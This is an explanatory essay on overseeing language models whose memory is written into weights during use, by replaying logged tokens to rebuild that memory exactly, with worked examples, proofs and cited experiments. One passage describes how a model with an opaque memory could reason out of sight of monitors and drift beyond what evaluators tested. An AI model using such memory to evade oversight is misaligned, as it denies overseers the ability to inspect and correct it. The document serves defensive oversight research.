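# Rebuilding test-time-trained memory from logged tokens: deterministic replay as oversight

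## Memory written into weights at inference, and the argument for replay

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have their own number, and it computes the likely next token from the earlier ones using a very large set of stored numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program runs the model on some text and scores its errors with a formula called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves every weight a small distance that way. This update is called a gradient step. Most models in public use take no more gradient steps after training ends. Anything they pick up in a later conversation is held in the text of that conversation, and their weights don't change.

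In test-time training (TTT), a model updates some of its weights during use by taking gradient steps on the text it is processing, and those weights serve as its memory. People cannot read this memory directly. But if fixed rules determine every step from the input, anyone with a record of the input can run the same model over it and arrive at the same weights. This is replay, an old technique in computer engineering. Whether it can help people oversee AI systems depends mostly on the practical matters of rounding, logging and cost.

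### How the memory works

Researchers divide the weights of such a model into two groups. Fast weights change on each sequence the model processes, while slow weights come out of ordinary training and, as *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) puts the distinction, remain fixed at inference, that is, during use. The general rule for the fast weights comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*:

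$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the fast weights after token $t$, $x_t$ for the token in the numerical form in which it reaches that layer of the network, $\eta$ for the step size and $\nabla\ell$ for the gradient of the loss. The loss in their design has nothing directly to do with guessing the next word. The layer uses slow weights to make two versions of the token, a key $\theta_K x_t$ and a value $\theta_V x_t$, and a small model $f$ inside the layer takes a step towards producing the value when given the key:

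$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t \rVert^2$$

To recall something, the layer makes a third version of the current token, the query, and runs $f$ on it with the current weights. Recalling is therefore a prediction made by $f$, which the layer trains each time it stores something. Ordinary training, before anybody uses the model, tunes the $\theta$s so that what the layer stores helps the model predict text.

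A memory with a single weight shows what this means for an overseer. Let $f(k) = wk$, take half the squared error as the loss, set $\eta$ to 0.5 and start from $w = 0$. The first token has key 1 and value 2, so the gradient is 0 − 2 = −2 and $w$ moves to 1. The next token has key 1 and value 4, so the gradient is 1 − 4 = −3 and $w$ moves to 2.5. Anyone with the two pairs, their order and the starting value will get 2.5 every time. Swapping the pairs gives 2. Someone who sees only the 2.5 cannot tell which tokens produced it, since a single token with key 1 and value 5 would give the same result.

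Updating after every token is slow because the gradients must be computed one after another. Sun and colleagues compute the gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the weights before the block. Later designs write once per block, or chunk. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), for instance, the model reads from the memory left by the previous chunk and adds the current chunk's entire contribution at the boundary. The fast weights return to their learned starting values between sequences.

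A model in use works in two modes. During prefill, it processes many existing tokens at once, such as those in the user's prompt. During decode, it generates new tokens one at a time, and each becomes an input in turn. Choosing a new token usually involves some randomness, but a replay doesn't need to repeat the choice because it reads the chosen token from the record and treats it as given text. A replay can therefore run an entire session as prefill. However, the two modes may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computer arithmetic rounds at each step. The rerun may reproduce the original memory bit for bit (exact replay) or only up to small numerical differences (approximate replay).

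### From fast weights to Titans and after

The idea is older than today's language models, though its historians disagree by a few years: *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) traces fast weights to the 1980s, *Select-TTT* (2026) to the early nineties. TTT itself began in computer vision, as a way to adapt a model to images unlike those in its training data. Sun and colleagues made it into a general-purpose layer for language models and tested it at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. Google's Titans design, which Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans + MIRAS*, describe, uses a deeper network as the memory and adds two terms to the update. Momentum carries part of the earlier steps forward, so that the tokens after a surprising one get stored too, and a decay term lets old content fade. With $\beta$ for the strength of the momentum and $\alpha$ for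 the decay, an update of this kind reads

$$S_t = \beta S_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad W_t = (1-\alpha)\,W_{t-1} + S_t$$

Continuing from step $t$ requires both $W_t$ and $S_t$. Together they form the memory state, meaning everything the next update depends on.

Development has since gone several ways. A primer from NVIDIA separates designs that train the memory on pairs of keys and values, as above, from designs like TTT-E2E, which train it on the error in the model's final predictions. *Select-TTT* belongs to a line of work that adds fast weights to an already trained model, in this case one with 4 billion weights. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) sets out the framework behind Hope, a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. *M²AdaptVLA* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses fast weights to let a robot arm remember, for example,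 which drawer was open before the arm closed it.

Probably no widely used model has such a memory, at least under that name. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) described deployed models as frozen, with changes arriving only in separate updates, and complained that the public learns little about those updates. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) stated that no frontier model could learn in its weights during use. In late October, Google published *The sleep framework*, a method for moving what a model has picked up during use into its long-term weights in scheduled offline phases, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, from November, still discusses it under the condition "If this design ships".

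One complication is that a small, linear relative of TTT memory is already in use. If $f$ is a plain matrix and the loss is half the squared error, the general update becomes $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,(W_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$, where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value. This is the rule behind DeltaNet, a family of layers that Sun and colleagues count as a forerunner of their own. Tan and colleagues built their robot's model on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and three quarters of the main blocks in their version are Gated DeltaNet blocks. Most of what holds for replaying fast weights should hold for this linear memory too.

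### What an overseer loses

Anthropic's Claude models keep their long-term memory in files. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an experiment in which Claude played Pokémon Red and wrote in its notes that a building was on the east side of a mountain, when it was actually on the west side. Relying on the note, the model fell off the same ledge three times. The researchers then had it review its notes between sessions. It compared them with the word-for-word record of play, found and fixed the wrong entry, and soon got through the mountain. A person with a text editor could have made the same correction, but if the mistake had been stored in fast weights, there would have been no entry to find.

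A 2026 sequence of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where much AI safety work first appears, offers terms for this difference. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, sorts the updates a model makes after release along two scales. The first runs from legible updates, such as notes in plain language, to inscrutable ones. Most changes to weights fall towards the inscrutable end, although the post grants that people may learn to interpret some of them. The second scale runs from bounded updates to unbounded ones, which can carry the model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested before release. The post rates every risk it discusses as much more severe when updates are both inscrutable and unbounded, because overseers then cannot look up how the model's goals have changed, easily notice that one copy has influenced another, or simply remove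 the memories of a model that has drifted too far. It also warns that a model that reads and writes an opaque memory without producing text could reason there at length, out of sight of monitors that read its written reasoning.

TTT memory that resets between sequences is among the harder kinds to interpret, but its drift cannot outlast the session. The reset does not limit how far the weights can move within a long session. The Oxford piece notes that users therefore interact with versions of the model (M′, M″ and so on) that nobody examined, because evaluators tested only the original model M.

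AI models may be able to interpret weights that people can't. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports on work by Rikiya Takehi of MIT and collaborators, who found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could look at the weights of a small network and work out that it had learned to play Pong. Astra also repaired a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights directly. Both models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. An overseer who wants to try such tools on a memory first needs the memory itself, which a transcript (the readable text of a session) does not contain.

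### Record and replay

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long ago. A running program's memory also changes millions of times a second, and nobody can store every version of it. ReVirt, a system from 2002, was built to reconstruct what an intruder had done to a computer. Ordinary logs left out too much for that, and they depended on an operating system that the intruder might control. ReVirt ran the whole operating system inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and kept its log outside that machine. It logged only what the machine could not recompute: outside input, such as keystrokes and network traffic, and the exact instruction at which each interrupt arrived. It did not need to log arithmetic, memory accesses or branches, because they come out the same when the machine starts from the same saved state and gets the same inputs. Logging slowed the machine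 by at most 8%, and several months of logs fit on one disk.

The debugger rr, which programmers use to step backwards through a crash, brought record and replay into daily use. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) state the general principle in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*. If a system records every input that crosses a boundary around a computation, and every source of chance inside it, then running the computation again with that record will reproduce the state inside the boundary. On programs that do little in parallel, rr takes less than twice the normal running time.

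In a language model, the prompts and tool results correspond to the keystrokes, the randomly drawn tokens correspond to the chance events, and the matrix arithmetic is the part that needs no record. The analogy is weakest for parallel computation, because threads that touch the same memory can finish in a different order on each run. ReVirt excluded machines with several processors for that reason, and rr avoids the problem by running one thread at a time. That solution is impractical for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models, because their speed comes from running thousands of threads at once. O'Callahan and colleagues could start from the observation that ordinary processors are mostly deterministic, but this has to be shown for a GPU serving many customers.

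### The argument in four premises

Applied to TTT memory, the case for replay needs the following.

1. The overseer has the starting weights: the slow weights, and the fast weights as they stood when the session began.
2. The update is deterministic, so that the same memory state and the same input always give the same next state.
3. The log contains every input that affected the memory, in order.
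4. The overseer can afford to run the replay.

Premises 1 to 3 imply, by induction, that the overseer can rebuild the memory state at any moment of the session. The overseer has the starting state and can compute each later state by applying the update rule to the previous state and the next logged input. The conclusion follows without premise 4, but it has no practical use unless premise 4 also holds.

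The third premise requires more than a transcript, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and different tokens produce different gradients. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an open model for office work, reports this problem in collecting sessions for training. It states that "A chat log is not an exact policy record", and its system stores the token IDs along with the model version. A replay log needs both, plus settings such as the chunk size. Even with such a log, the overseer has to run the entire network and not just the update rule, because the $x_t$ in the formula is the lower layers' output for that token, and some of those layers may have fast weights of their own.

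*The Log is the Agent* (2026) presents a system that restores an agent's working state by looking up the model's recorded replies instead of calling the model again. This takes less compute than rerunning the model, and it is a sensible way to avoid the randomness of language models when the state is stored outside the model. It does not work for a TTT memory, which is stored in the model's weights and cannot be rebuilt from the replies alone.

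A replay can also go wrong unnoticed. If a tool result is missing from the log, or the overseer has loaded a slightly different model version, the rerun will finish without an error but produce the wrong memory. To detect this, the overseer needs something to compare the result with, such as a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the memory state that the operator stored at the time. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a client pays an outside company to fine-tune a model (train a finished model further) and wants to check that the company did the work. The company commits to hashed records of every step and to periodic checkpoints (saved copies of the full training state) before it learns which steps the auditor will pick. The auditor then restarts from the nearest earlier checkpoint and recomputes. The paper notes that saved weights alone are not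 enough. A checkpoint must also include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. *Transfiver* (2026) suggests testing whether a saved state is complete by loading it into a fresh process, giving it the next input, and checking whether the same next state comes out.

Replay gives the overseer the actual memory at a chosen moment, which they can query, compare with its starting point, or put through the safety tests that the original model passed. It doesn't make that memory intelligible. In the one-weight example, replay produces 2.5, which is as uninformative as before. The Oxford piece recommends limits on drift and detailed logs of what a model learned after release, and a token log with a working replay would partly meet both recommendations.

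No published paper appears to propose or test this scheme for overseeing TTT memory. The argument combines work on debugging, training audits, agent software and TTT, and evidence for one part does not necessarily support the others. In the most encouraging result, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, in fine-tuning jobs that used arithmetic rules chosen to be deterministic. A TTT memory would instead be updated mid-conversation, on a busy server handling other people's requests at the same time.

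## TTT-E2E: rebuilding the memory of one session from its tokens

TTT-E2E is probably the easiest published TTT design to replay. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Stanford, NVIDIA, UC Berkeley and the Astera Institute, December 2025) introduced it. Its memory starts from the same weights in every session, takes only tokens as input, and changes about once every thousand tokens. An overseer with the right records could rebuild that memory exactly on a machine that always rounds the same way, but most of the work is in identifying which records are needed.

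### How TTT-E2E writes to its memory

TTT-E2E is a Transformer, the usual design for language models, built from a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. In an ordinary Transformer, attention covers all the earlier text, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. TTT-E2E limits every attention layer to the latest 8,192 tokens and relies on fast weights for anything older.

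The fast weights are MLP layers in the last quarter of the model's blocks. That means 6 of 24 blocks in the 760-million-weight model and 8 of 32 in the largest model, which has about 3 billion weights. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. The attention layers stay frozen because updating them during use made ordinary training unstable.

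The memory trains on the model's error in predicting the next token. Before token $x_t$ arrives, the model has given every possible token a probability, and the loss is

$$\ell_t(W) = -\log p_W(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This is small if the model expected $x_t$ and large if it did not. The model averages the gradients over a chunk of $b = 1{,}024$ tokens (1K) and then takes one step:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t=(i-1)b+1}^{ib} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

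Ordinary training picks the starting weights $W_0$ so that the model predicts well after steps like these. All the predictions in chunk $i$ use $W_{i-1}$, so the content of a chunk reaches the fast weights only when the next chunk begins. Until then the model depends on attention to remember it, so the attention window must be at least as long as a chunk. *NL-4 — End-to-end test-time training*, a course notebook that traces the released code, reports that the code adds gradient clipping to the formula. Clipping scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit.

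The model's own output enters the memory on the same schedule. During decoding, the model takes a gradient step each time its new tokens fill a chunk, then continues with the updated weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* describes this for a prompt that ends exactly at a chunk boundary, which real prompts seldom do. A 2,500-token prompt, for example, fills two 1,024-token chunks and leaves 452 tokens. A server could hold those until the model has generated 572 more, then take one step on the user's text and the model's together. It could also treat the 452 as a short chunk and begin a new one with the reply. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different memories.

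### The proof by induction

Let $\theta$ stand for the slow weights and $c$ for the settings: chunk size, attention window, step size, clipping limit, number format and program code. Let $C_i$ stand for the tokens of chunk $i$ together with the one just before them, from which the model makes the chunk's first prediction. After each chunk the model carries forward its fast weights $W_i$ and its attention caches $A_i$, which are the keys and values that each block has stored for the latest 8,192 tokens. Processing a chunk is then a single function:

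$$(W_i, A_i) = U_{\theta,c}(W_{i-1}, A_{i-1}, C_i)$$

The claim is that the starting weights, the tokens up to the end of chunk $i$ and the settings together fix $W_i$ and $A_i$.

Before the first chunk, the fast weights are $W_0$, which comes with the model, and the caches are empty, so the original run and the replay begin in the same state.

*Step.* Suppose the two runs agree on $W_{i-1}$ and $A_{i-1}$. Both apply the same function $U$ to the same $C_i$, with the same $\theta$ and $c$, so they also agree on $W_i$ and $A_i$. By induction, they agree after every chunk.

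The overseer can stop the replay at any chunk, since later tokens don't affect earlier states. The fast weights change only at chunk boundaries, so the state at token 5,000 consists of $W_4$, the caches, and the 904 tokens in the unfinished chunk.

*Universal Test-Time Training* gives the same recurrence for its own design, with more in the state, including the optimizer's buffers. The proof also covers designs with momentum, such as the one in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, where only the weights and momentum at the end of a chunk pass to the next.

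The proof assumes that $U$ is a function. This is true of the mathematical $U$ by definition, but it has to be tested for a running program, because rounding on a GPU can make it false. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence from reinforcement learning, where a program trains a model by rewarding its correct answers. Repeating an update with the same batch, order and tokens gave an identical result in all 17 runs checked. Those runs were research training jobs, though, and identical results are harder to get in a public service.

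A checkpoint is incomplete without the attention caches. In the last quarter of the blocks, the cached keys and values depend on the output of lower MLPs, some of which have been updated since those entries were stored. According to *NL-4 — End-to-end test-time training*, the code keeps the old entries after an update. If an overseer saved only $W_i$ and later used it to rerun the latest 8,192 tokens, the caches would fill with entries computed with the new weights, and the next gradient would be slightly wrong. Replaying the session from the start avoids this error because it rebuilds the caches along the way.

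Tan and colleagues already replay single memory writes when they train their robot's model. They save the camera images and the memory as it stood before the last write of a training segment, then perform that write again at the start of the next segment. They do this to let later errors correct how the model writes, not for oversight, but their test for a correct replay would also suit an overseer. It requires the order and timestamps of the stored entries to match exactly, and the fast weights to match up to numerical precision.

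### Random sampling

The long-output tests of TTT-E2E used sampling from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, with a penalty on repetition. Sampling again with different random numbers would soon produce different text, but a replay reads the drawn tokens from the log instead. Each drawn token affects the memory as the target of one prediction and as part of the input for later ones, and the log supplies its value for both. The sampler's settings affect the memory only through the tokens drawn, because the loss uses the model's own probabilities, not the sampler's adjusted ones.

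The overseer therefore doesn't need the sampler's random seed to rebuild the memory. The seed would help with a different check, whether the model produced these tokens or somebody inserted them afterwards. Replay needs a seed only if the update itself uses random numbers, for example to round up or down at random, and the published TTT-E2E update uses none.

### Order and chunk boundaries

The right tokens alone are not enough to rebuild the memory, as the one-weight example shows. The weight again starts at $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.5 and a loss of $\tfrac12(wk - v)^2$, so the gradient is $(wk - v)k$. This time the memory receives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1).

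If each pair gets its own update, the first gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, which moves $w$ to 1. The second gradient is (2 − 1) × 2 = 2, which moves $w$ back to 0. The table shows the results of other procedures on the same two pairs.

| How the pairs enter | Path of $w$ | Final $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), then (2, 1), one update each | 0 → 1 → 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1), then (1, 2), one update each | 0 → 1 → 1.5 | 1.5 |
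| Both in one chunk, gradients averaged | 0 → 1 | 1 |

The order of the pairs in the averaged chunk makes no difference, because both gradients are computed at $w = 0$. Tan and colleagues use this property in a robot with three cameras. Their model adds up the contributions of all three views before it changes any weight, because updating after each view would make the memory depend on the order of the cameras. In TTT-E2E, order matters even with averaging, because the loss for each token depends on the tokens before it, so shuffling a chunk changes the gradients themselves.

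An overseer who replays a session with the wrong chunk size could end up examining a memory that behaves very differently from the original. *NL-4 — End-to-end test-time training* includes a toy model trained to update its memory every 4 tokens, on sequences that each follow their own rule. With chunks of 4, its average loss is 0.374. With chunks of 16, the loss roughly doubles, and with a single chunk of 64, the whole sequence, the model does no better than chance. With an update after every token, the loss rises above 50,000, because the step size suits averaged gradients and is too large for single ones. The model is tiny, and these figures measure prediction, not the distance between two memories.

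The linear memories already in use are easier to replay. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* notes that the chunk size in Gated DeltaNet affects only hardware efficiency, not the output. An overseer could therefore replay such a memory in chunks of any convenient length, apart from differences in rounding.

### What a sufficient log contains

The main entry in the log is the sequence of token IDs. Saving the text and tokenizing it again later usually gives the same IDs, but not always. For example, a model may generate "HAVING" as H and AVING, while the tokenizer would split it into HAV and ING. To measure how often this happens, Dong and Qin had four models answer 256 prompts eight times each in three settings, decoded the answers to text, encoded the text again and compared the tokens. In the worst setting, 5.2% of the answers had different tokens, and at most 0.08% of all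 tokens differed in any setting.

Even a rare mismatch matters for a TTT memory because it can move every later chunk boundary. In 201 of the 274 mismatched stretches that Dong and Qin found, re-encoding merged tokens that the model had produced separately, and in 8 it split tokens, so about three quarters of the stretches changed the number of tokens. If re-encoding turns two tokens into one in the third chunk, that chunk takes in a token from the fourth, the fourth takes one from the fifth, and so on to the end of the session. At the worst measured rate, a session of 100,000 tokens would contain 80 altered tokens.

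The altered tokens also change the gradients directly. In the main experiment of the same paper, splitting about one token in 25 moved a training update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch of texts did. That rate is far higher than the natural one, and a reinforcement-learning update is not a TTT write, so the result is weak evidence of how far a real memory would drift.

Boundaries between messages cause a similar problem. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a request that ends in "pipe" and a continuation that begins with "line". The two strings become one token if they are encoded together and two if they are encoded separately. A text log that joins the messages does not show which tokens the model processed.

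*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a common chat interface that keeps no tokens between turns. At each turn, the server receives the conversation as structured text, drops the model's earlier analysis and encodes the rest again. If a TTT model ran behind such an interface, the dropped analysis would still affect its memory if it carried that memory across turns, but not if it reset it each turn. The visible conversation could be the same in both cases, so the log has to record the exact token IDs that the model processed on each call.

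*ProRL Agent* (2026), a system for training agents, already keeps such a record. It attaches the input and output token IDs to every message and tokenizes only new text, such as the result of a tool call.

Besides the tokens, a log needs the following entries, most of which the operator writes once per session.

| Entry | Why the memory depends on it |
|---|---|
| Weight version | It supplies the slow weights and the starting fast weights. |
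| Code version | Small details of the program alter the update. |
| Tokenizer version | It links the IDs to readable text, and it is essential if any part of the log is text. |
| Chunk boundaries | They decide which tokens share a gradient step, including leftovers at the end of a prompt. |
| Learning rates and clipping limit | They set the length of each step. |
| Number precision | A 16-bit and a 32-bit run round differently. |
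| Resets | They mark where the memory returned to its starting values. |
| Random seeds, if any | They matter where the update itself uses random numbers. |

The entry for code has to capture small details of the update. In the robot model of Tan and colleagues, the update normalizes one quantity with the sample standard deviation and another with the population variance. Tan and colleagues warn that this difference matters when reproducing the update with a standard library routine. A replay program that used the same formula for both would produce a slightly different memory.

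In the layers of Sun and colleagues, the learning rate varies from token to token, but the model computes it from the token and a slow weight, so the log needs only the base rate. The TTT-E2E paper gives no value for its learning rate $\eta$, so an overseer would have to get it from the configuration of the model that ran.

TTT-E2E returns its fast weights to $W_0$ for each new document, so the operator of a chat service has to decide what counts as a new document. Retries are also a hazard, because if a server fails after a write and then processes the same chunk again, the memory contains that chunk twice. Tan and colleagues avoid this by reusing the stored prediction on a retry without writing again. A server without such a rule would have to log each write separately.

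A name like "v2" is too vague to identify a version. Zhang and Cao register each tokenizer under a hash of its contents, including its vocabulary and its rules for normalizing text, and never continue a session under a different version. This strictness is justified because when they compared another fast tokenizer with the reference one on a very large collection of text, they found 558 disagreements in about 42 billion comparisons, and every case they kept came from different versions of the Unicode character tables. The same practice would work for weights and code.

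### How much space the log saves

An operator could skip replay and save the memory after every chunk. In the 760-million-weight version of TTT-E2E, the fast weights are 88 million values, so each save would take 352 MB at 32 bits per value. The 1,024 tokens that produced the latest change take about 4 KB at 4 bytes each, roughly 86,000 times less.

Over a full session of 128K tokens, the log grows to about half a megabyte, while 128 saved memories take 45 GB. Since a token ID and a weight both take four bytes here, the log becomes as large as a single saved memory only after 88 million tokens. Logging each token's position in the text along with its ID changes little. Zhang and Cao put the storage needed for both at tens of bytes per token, and even at 50 bytes, a chunk would need 51 KB.

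The comparison understates the storage that saved memories need, because a checkpoint from which the session can continue must also include the attention caches. Each of the 24 blocks stores 1,536 numbers for each token's key and another 1,536 for its value, assuming the standard arrangement. With 8,192 tokens in the window, that makes about 604 million numbers, nearly seven times as many as the fast weights. Replay saves the operator this storage but takes the overseer computing time. It also needs the model's own weights, about 3 GB at 32 bits, but one copy serves every session.

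Text is unusually compact, so logging other inputs saves much less space. In Tan and colleagues' robot model, the fast weights for vision hold 1,052,672 values, or 4.2 MB. Each write uses images from three cameras, and the team saves the images, not just the features the model extracted from them, so that the write can be replayed exactly. Three uncompressed colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, a common camera format, take 2.8 MB, so a log of inputs that size would save little space over a copy of the memory.

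### From the memory back to the log

Replay rebuilds the memory from the tokens, but it can't be reversed, because different token sequences can produce the same memory. In the table of one-weight updates, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) brought $w$ back to 0, its value before any input.

TTT-E2E also has exact collisions, where different logs produce the same memory. Two sessions that share their first 4,096 tokens and then differ for up to 1,023 more have identical fast weights, because the differing tokens have not yet filled a chunk. All sessions have identical fast weights after a reset. The 88 million values hold about 2.8 billion bits, and a token from the model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 entries carries at most 17 bits. Past about 166 million tokens, there are more possible logs than possible memories, so some logs must produce the same memory.

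A session of 128K tokens is well below that limit, and nearly every such session may well leave a slightly different memory. Even then, the text could not be read directly from the memory, because the final weights reflect only the sum of 128 steps, each an average over 1,024 tokens. Anyone working backwards would have to find a text whose steps add up to that total.

Checking a proposed log against a hash of the original memory is much easier. Under exact replay, a mismatch proves that the log, the model version or a setting is wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because somebody could have altered tokens in the last unfinished chunk without changing the fast weights. To cover those tokens, the operator would have to hash the log as well as the memory.

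An operator who wants to replay a session must therefore save the tokens as the session happens, because nobody can count on extracting them from the weights later. The operator must also keep everything the user typed for as long as an overseer might want to look, which is a real privacy problem. Deleting the log would solve that problem, but it would also remove any chance of rebuilding the memory.

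## Unlearning at Scale: exact replay of gradient updates from a log

The closest published experiment to a replay of TTT memory is a replay of ordinary fine-tuning. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) fine-tuned three open models on text, logged the inputs to every update, and then replayed the updates from the log. For all three models, the replayed weights matched the original fine-tuned weights bit for bit.

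The purpose was unlearning, or removing the effect of particular examples from a trained model, for instance after someone asks a company to erase their data. The most direct way is to return to a checkpoint from before the model saw those examples and retrain without them. This is convincing only if the rerun is exact, because otherwise the rerun itself would cause some of the change in the weights.

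Fine-tuning and TTT have the same structure. A fine-tuning program starts from known weights, takes a batch of recorded data, computes the gradient, updates the weights and repeats. TTT-E2E does the same with a chunk of the session in place of the batch. The proof in *Unlearning at Scale* uses the same induction as the proof for TTT-E2E, and Abdullah X calls it "intentionally elementary". The proof's assumptions about how a training program behaves still needed testing with a real program on a real GPU.

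Fine-tuning is in some ways harder to replay than test-time training. These runs updated all the weights of each model, up to 2.8 billion, while the 760-million-weight version of TTT-E2E updates only 88 million. The longest runs took 1,266 steps, about ten times as many as TTT-E2E takes in a 128K-token session. But each job had a GPU to itself, which makes replay easier and which a chat session seldom has.

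### What the log holds

Before training, the program writes a plan that orders the examples and divides them into microbatches, small groups that the GPU processes together. In these runs, each microbatch has one to eight examples. The program adds up the gradients of several microbatches before each weight update, and it writes a 32-byte record for each microbatch.

| Field | Bytes | Use in the replay |
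|---|---|---|
| Tag for the example IDs | 8 | Checks the IDs and their order against a separate list |
| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces any random draws |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the length of the step |
| Optimizer step number | 4 | Assigns the microbatch to an update |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Confirms the shape of the batch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects damage to the record |

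The 32 bytes are only part of the log. The example IDs are in a separate list, and the replay program looks up the text of the examples in a third file. For Pythia 2.8B, a research model with 2.8 billion weights, the records take 0.65 MB and the list of IDs takes 3.5 MB, which together is 0.037% of the size of a single checkpoint. IDs make sense in fine-tuning because the same example can come up several times (five times in one of these runs), whereas each chat session is new text.

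The runs used the AdamW optimizer, whose updates depend on running averages of past gradients as well as on the weights. Abdullah X therefore counts a replay as exact only if every weight is identical and the optimizer state hashes match.

The rest of the method limits variation between runs. Each run used one GPU, fixed software versions and deterministic kernels, and the program reset its random number generators before every microbatch. The developers of PyTorch, the software library used, don't guarantee identical results across releases or devices, and the paper claims equality only within the recorded environment.

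All of this has to be in place before training begins. If a developer did not record the seeds and data order, or kept no checkpoint from before the disputed examples, nobody can count on an exact replay later.

### Three models rebuilt exactly

The smallest model was Pythia 160M. The third was Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which Abdullah X fine-tuned on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors.

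| Model | GPU | Values compared | Examples left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | RTX A6000 | 162,322,944 | Four separate requests, from 20 to 1,013 |
| Pythia 2.8B | A100 | 2,775,208,960 | 1,013 of 20,256 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RTX A6000 | 1,498,482,688 | 400 of 4,000 |

Each model went through two kinds of replay. In the plain replay, the program reran the whole log and compared the result with the original weights. In the deletion replay, it removed the chosen examples' text from the file that the replay reads, then ran the log without those examples. It compared that result with a separate reference run, which had the full file but gave the chosen examples no weight in the loss. In every comparison, the weights were identical and the optimizer states matched.

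The deletion result is a little weaker than it looks because the reference run and the replay share most of their code, so a bug in the shared part would affect both and go unnoticed. The comparison does establish that the log and the reduced data file contain everything the program needs.

An exact deletion need not change how the model behaves. On the 400 questions left out of the Llama run, the average score for the probability of the right answer was 0.168 in the original model and 0.167 after deletion. Abdullah X draws no conclusion from this, because nobody measured the model before fine-tuning, and it may have learned little about the fictional authors. An overseer would face the same ambiguity if removing a document from the log barely changed a memory's answers, because the document may have had little effect on the memory.

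### Why the other examples keep their places

Retraining without certain examples can give different results depending on what fills their places in the batches. The deletion replay replaces each removed example with a dummy sequence that has no weight, so every other example keeps its original microbatch, seed and learning rate. Retraining could instead close the gaps and pack the remaining examples into full batches.

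The one-weight memory shows why the two differ. Suppose every key is 1, so the gradient for a value $v$ is $w - v$. The weight starts at $w = 0$ and is trained on the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in two batches of two, with the gradients summed in each batch and a step size of 0.25. Now suppose the value 4 is left out.

| Procedure | First batch | Second batch | Path of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 0 → 1.5 → 4.25 |
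| Value 4 left out, slot kept | 2, empty | 6, 8 | 0 → 0.5 → 3.75 |
| Value 4 left out, rest repacked | 2, 6 | 8 | 0 → 2 → 3.5 |

With repacking, the memory receives the value 6 one step earlier, when $w$ is different, so the gradient for that value is different too. In a real run, repacking can also change the number of updates and the learning rate that each example gets.

For Pythia 160M, Abdullah X measured the straight-line distance between the weights from slot-keeping and those from each of two alternatives, repacking and filtering. Filtering kept the original batches but left out the missing examples without putting dummies in their place.

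| Examples left out | Slots kept | Filtered | Repacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in the run | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late in the run | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

The paper reports these distances only to show that the results differ, not to measure quality. The filtered column is still surprising, because filtering removes the same terms from the same sums and so, with exact arithmetic, should give the same weights as keeping the slots. The gap presumably comes from rounding, which can change with the shape of a batch. With only 20 examples missing, this gap grew almost as large as the one from repacking. A replay of a TTT memory should therefore reproduce the shape of each computation as well as its data.

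The definition includes two more rules. The program sums the losses instead of averaging them over the examples present, because averaging would give the remaining examples more weight whenever one was missing. TTT-E2E divides by a chunk size of 1,024, which has the same effect as long as the replay still divides by 1,024. The program also skips an update if all its examples are missing, because AdamW can change the model's weights even when the gradient is zero. The same issue applies to a Titans memory, because its momentum and decay would change it during an empty chunk. The overseer has to choose beforehand whether to skip empty updates, since both choices are defensible but answer different questions.

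### Leaving one input out of a session

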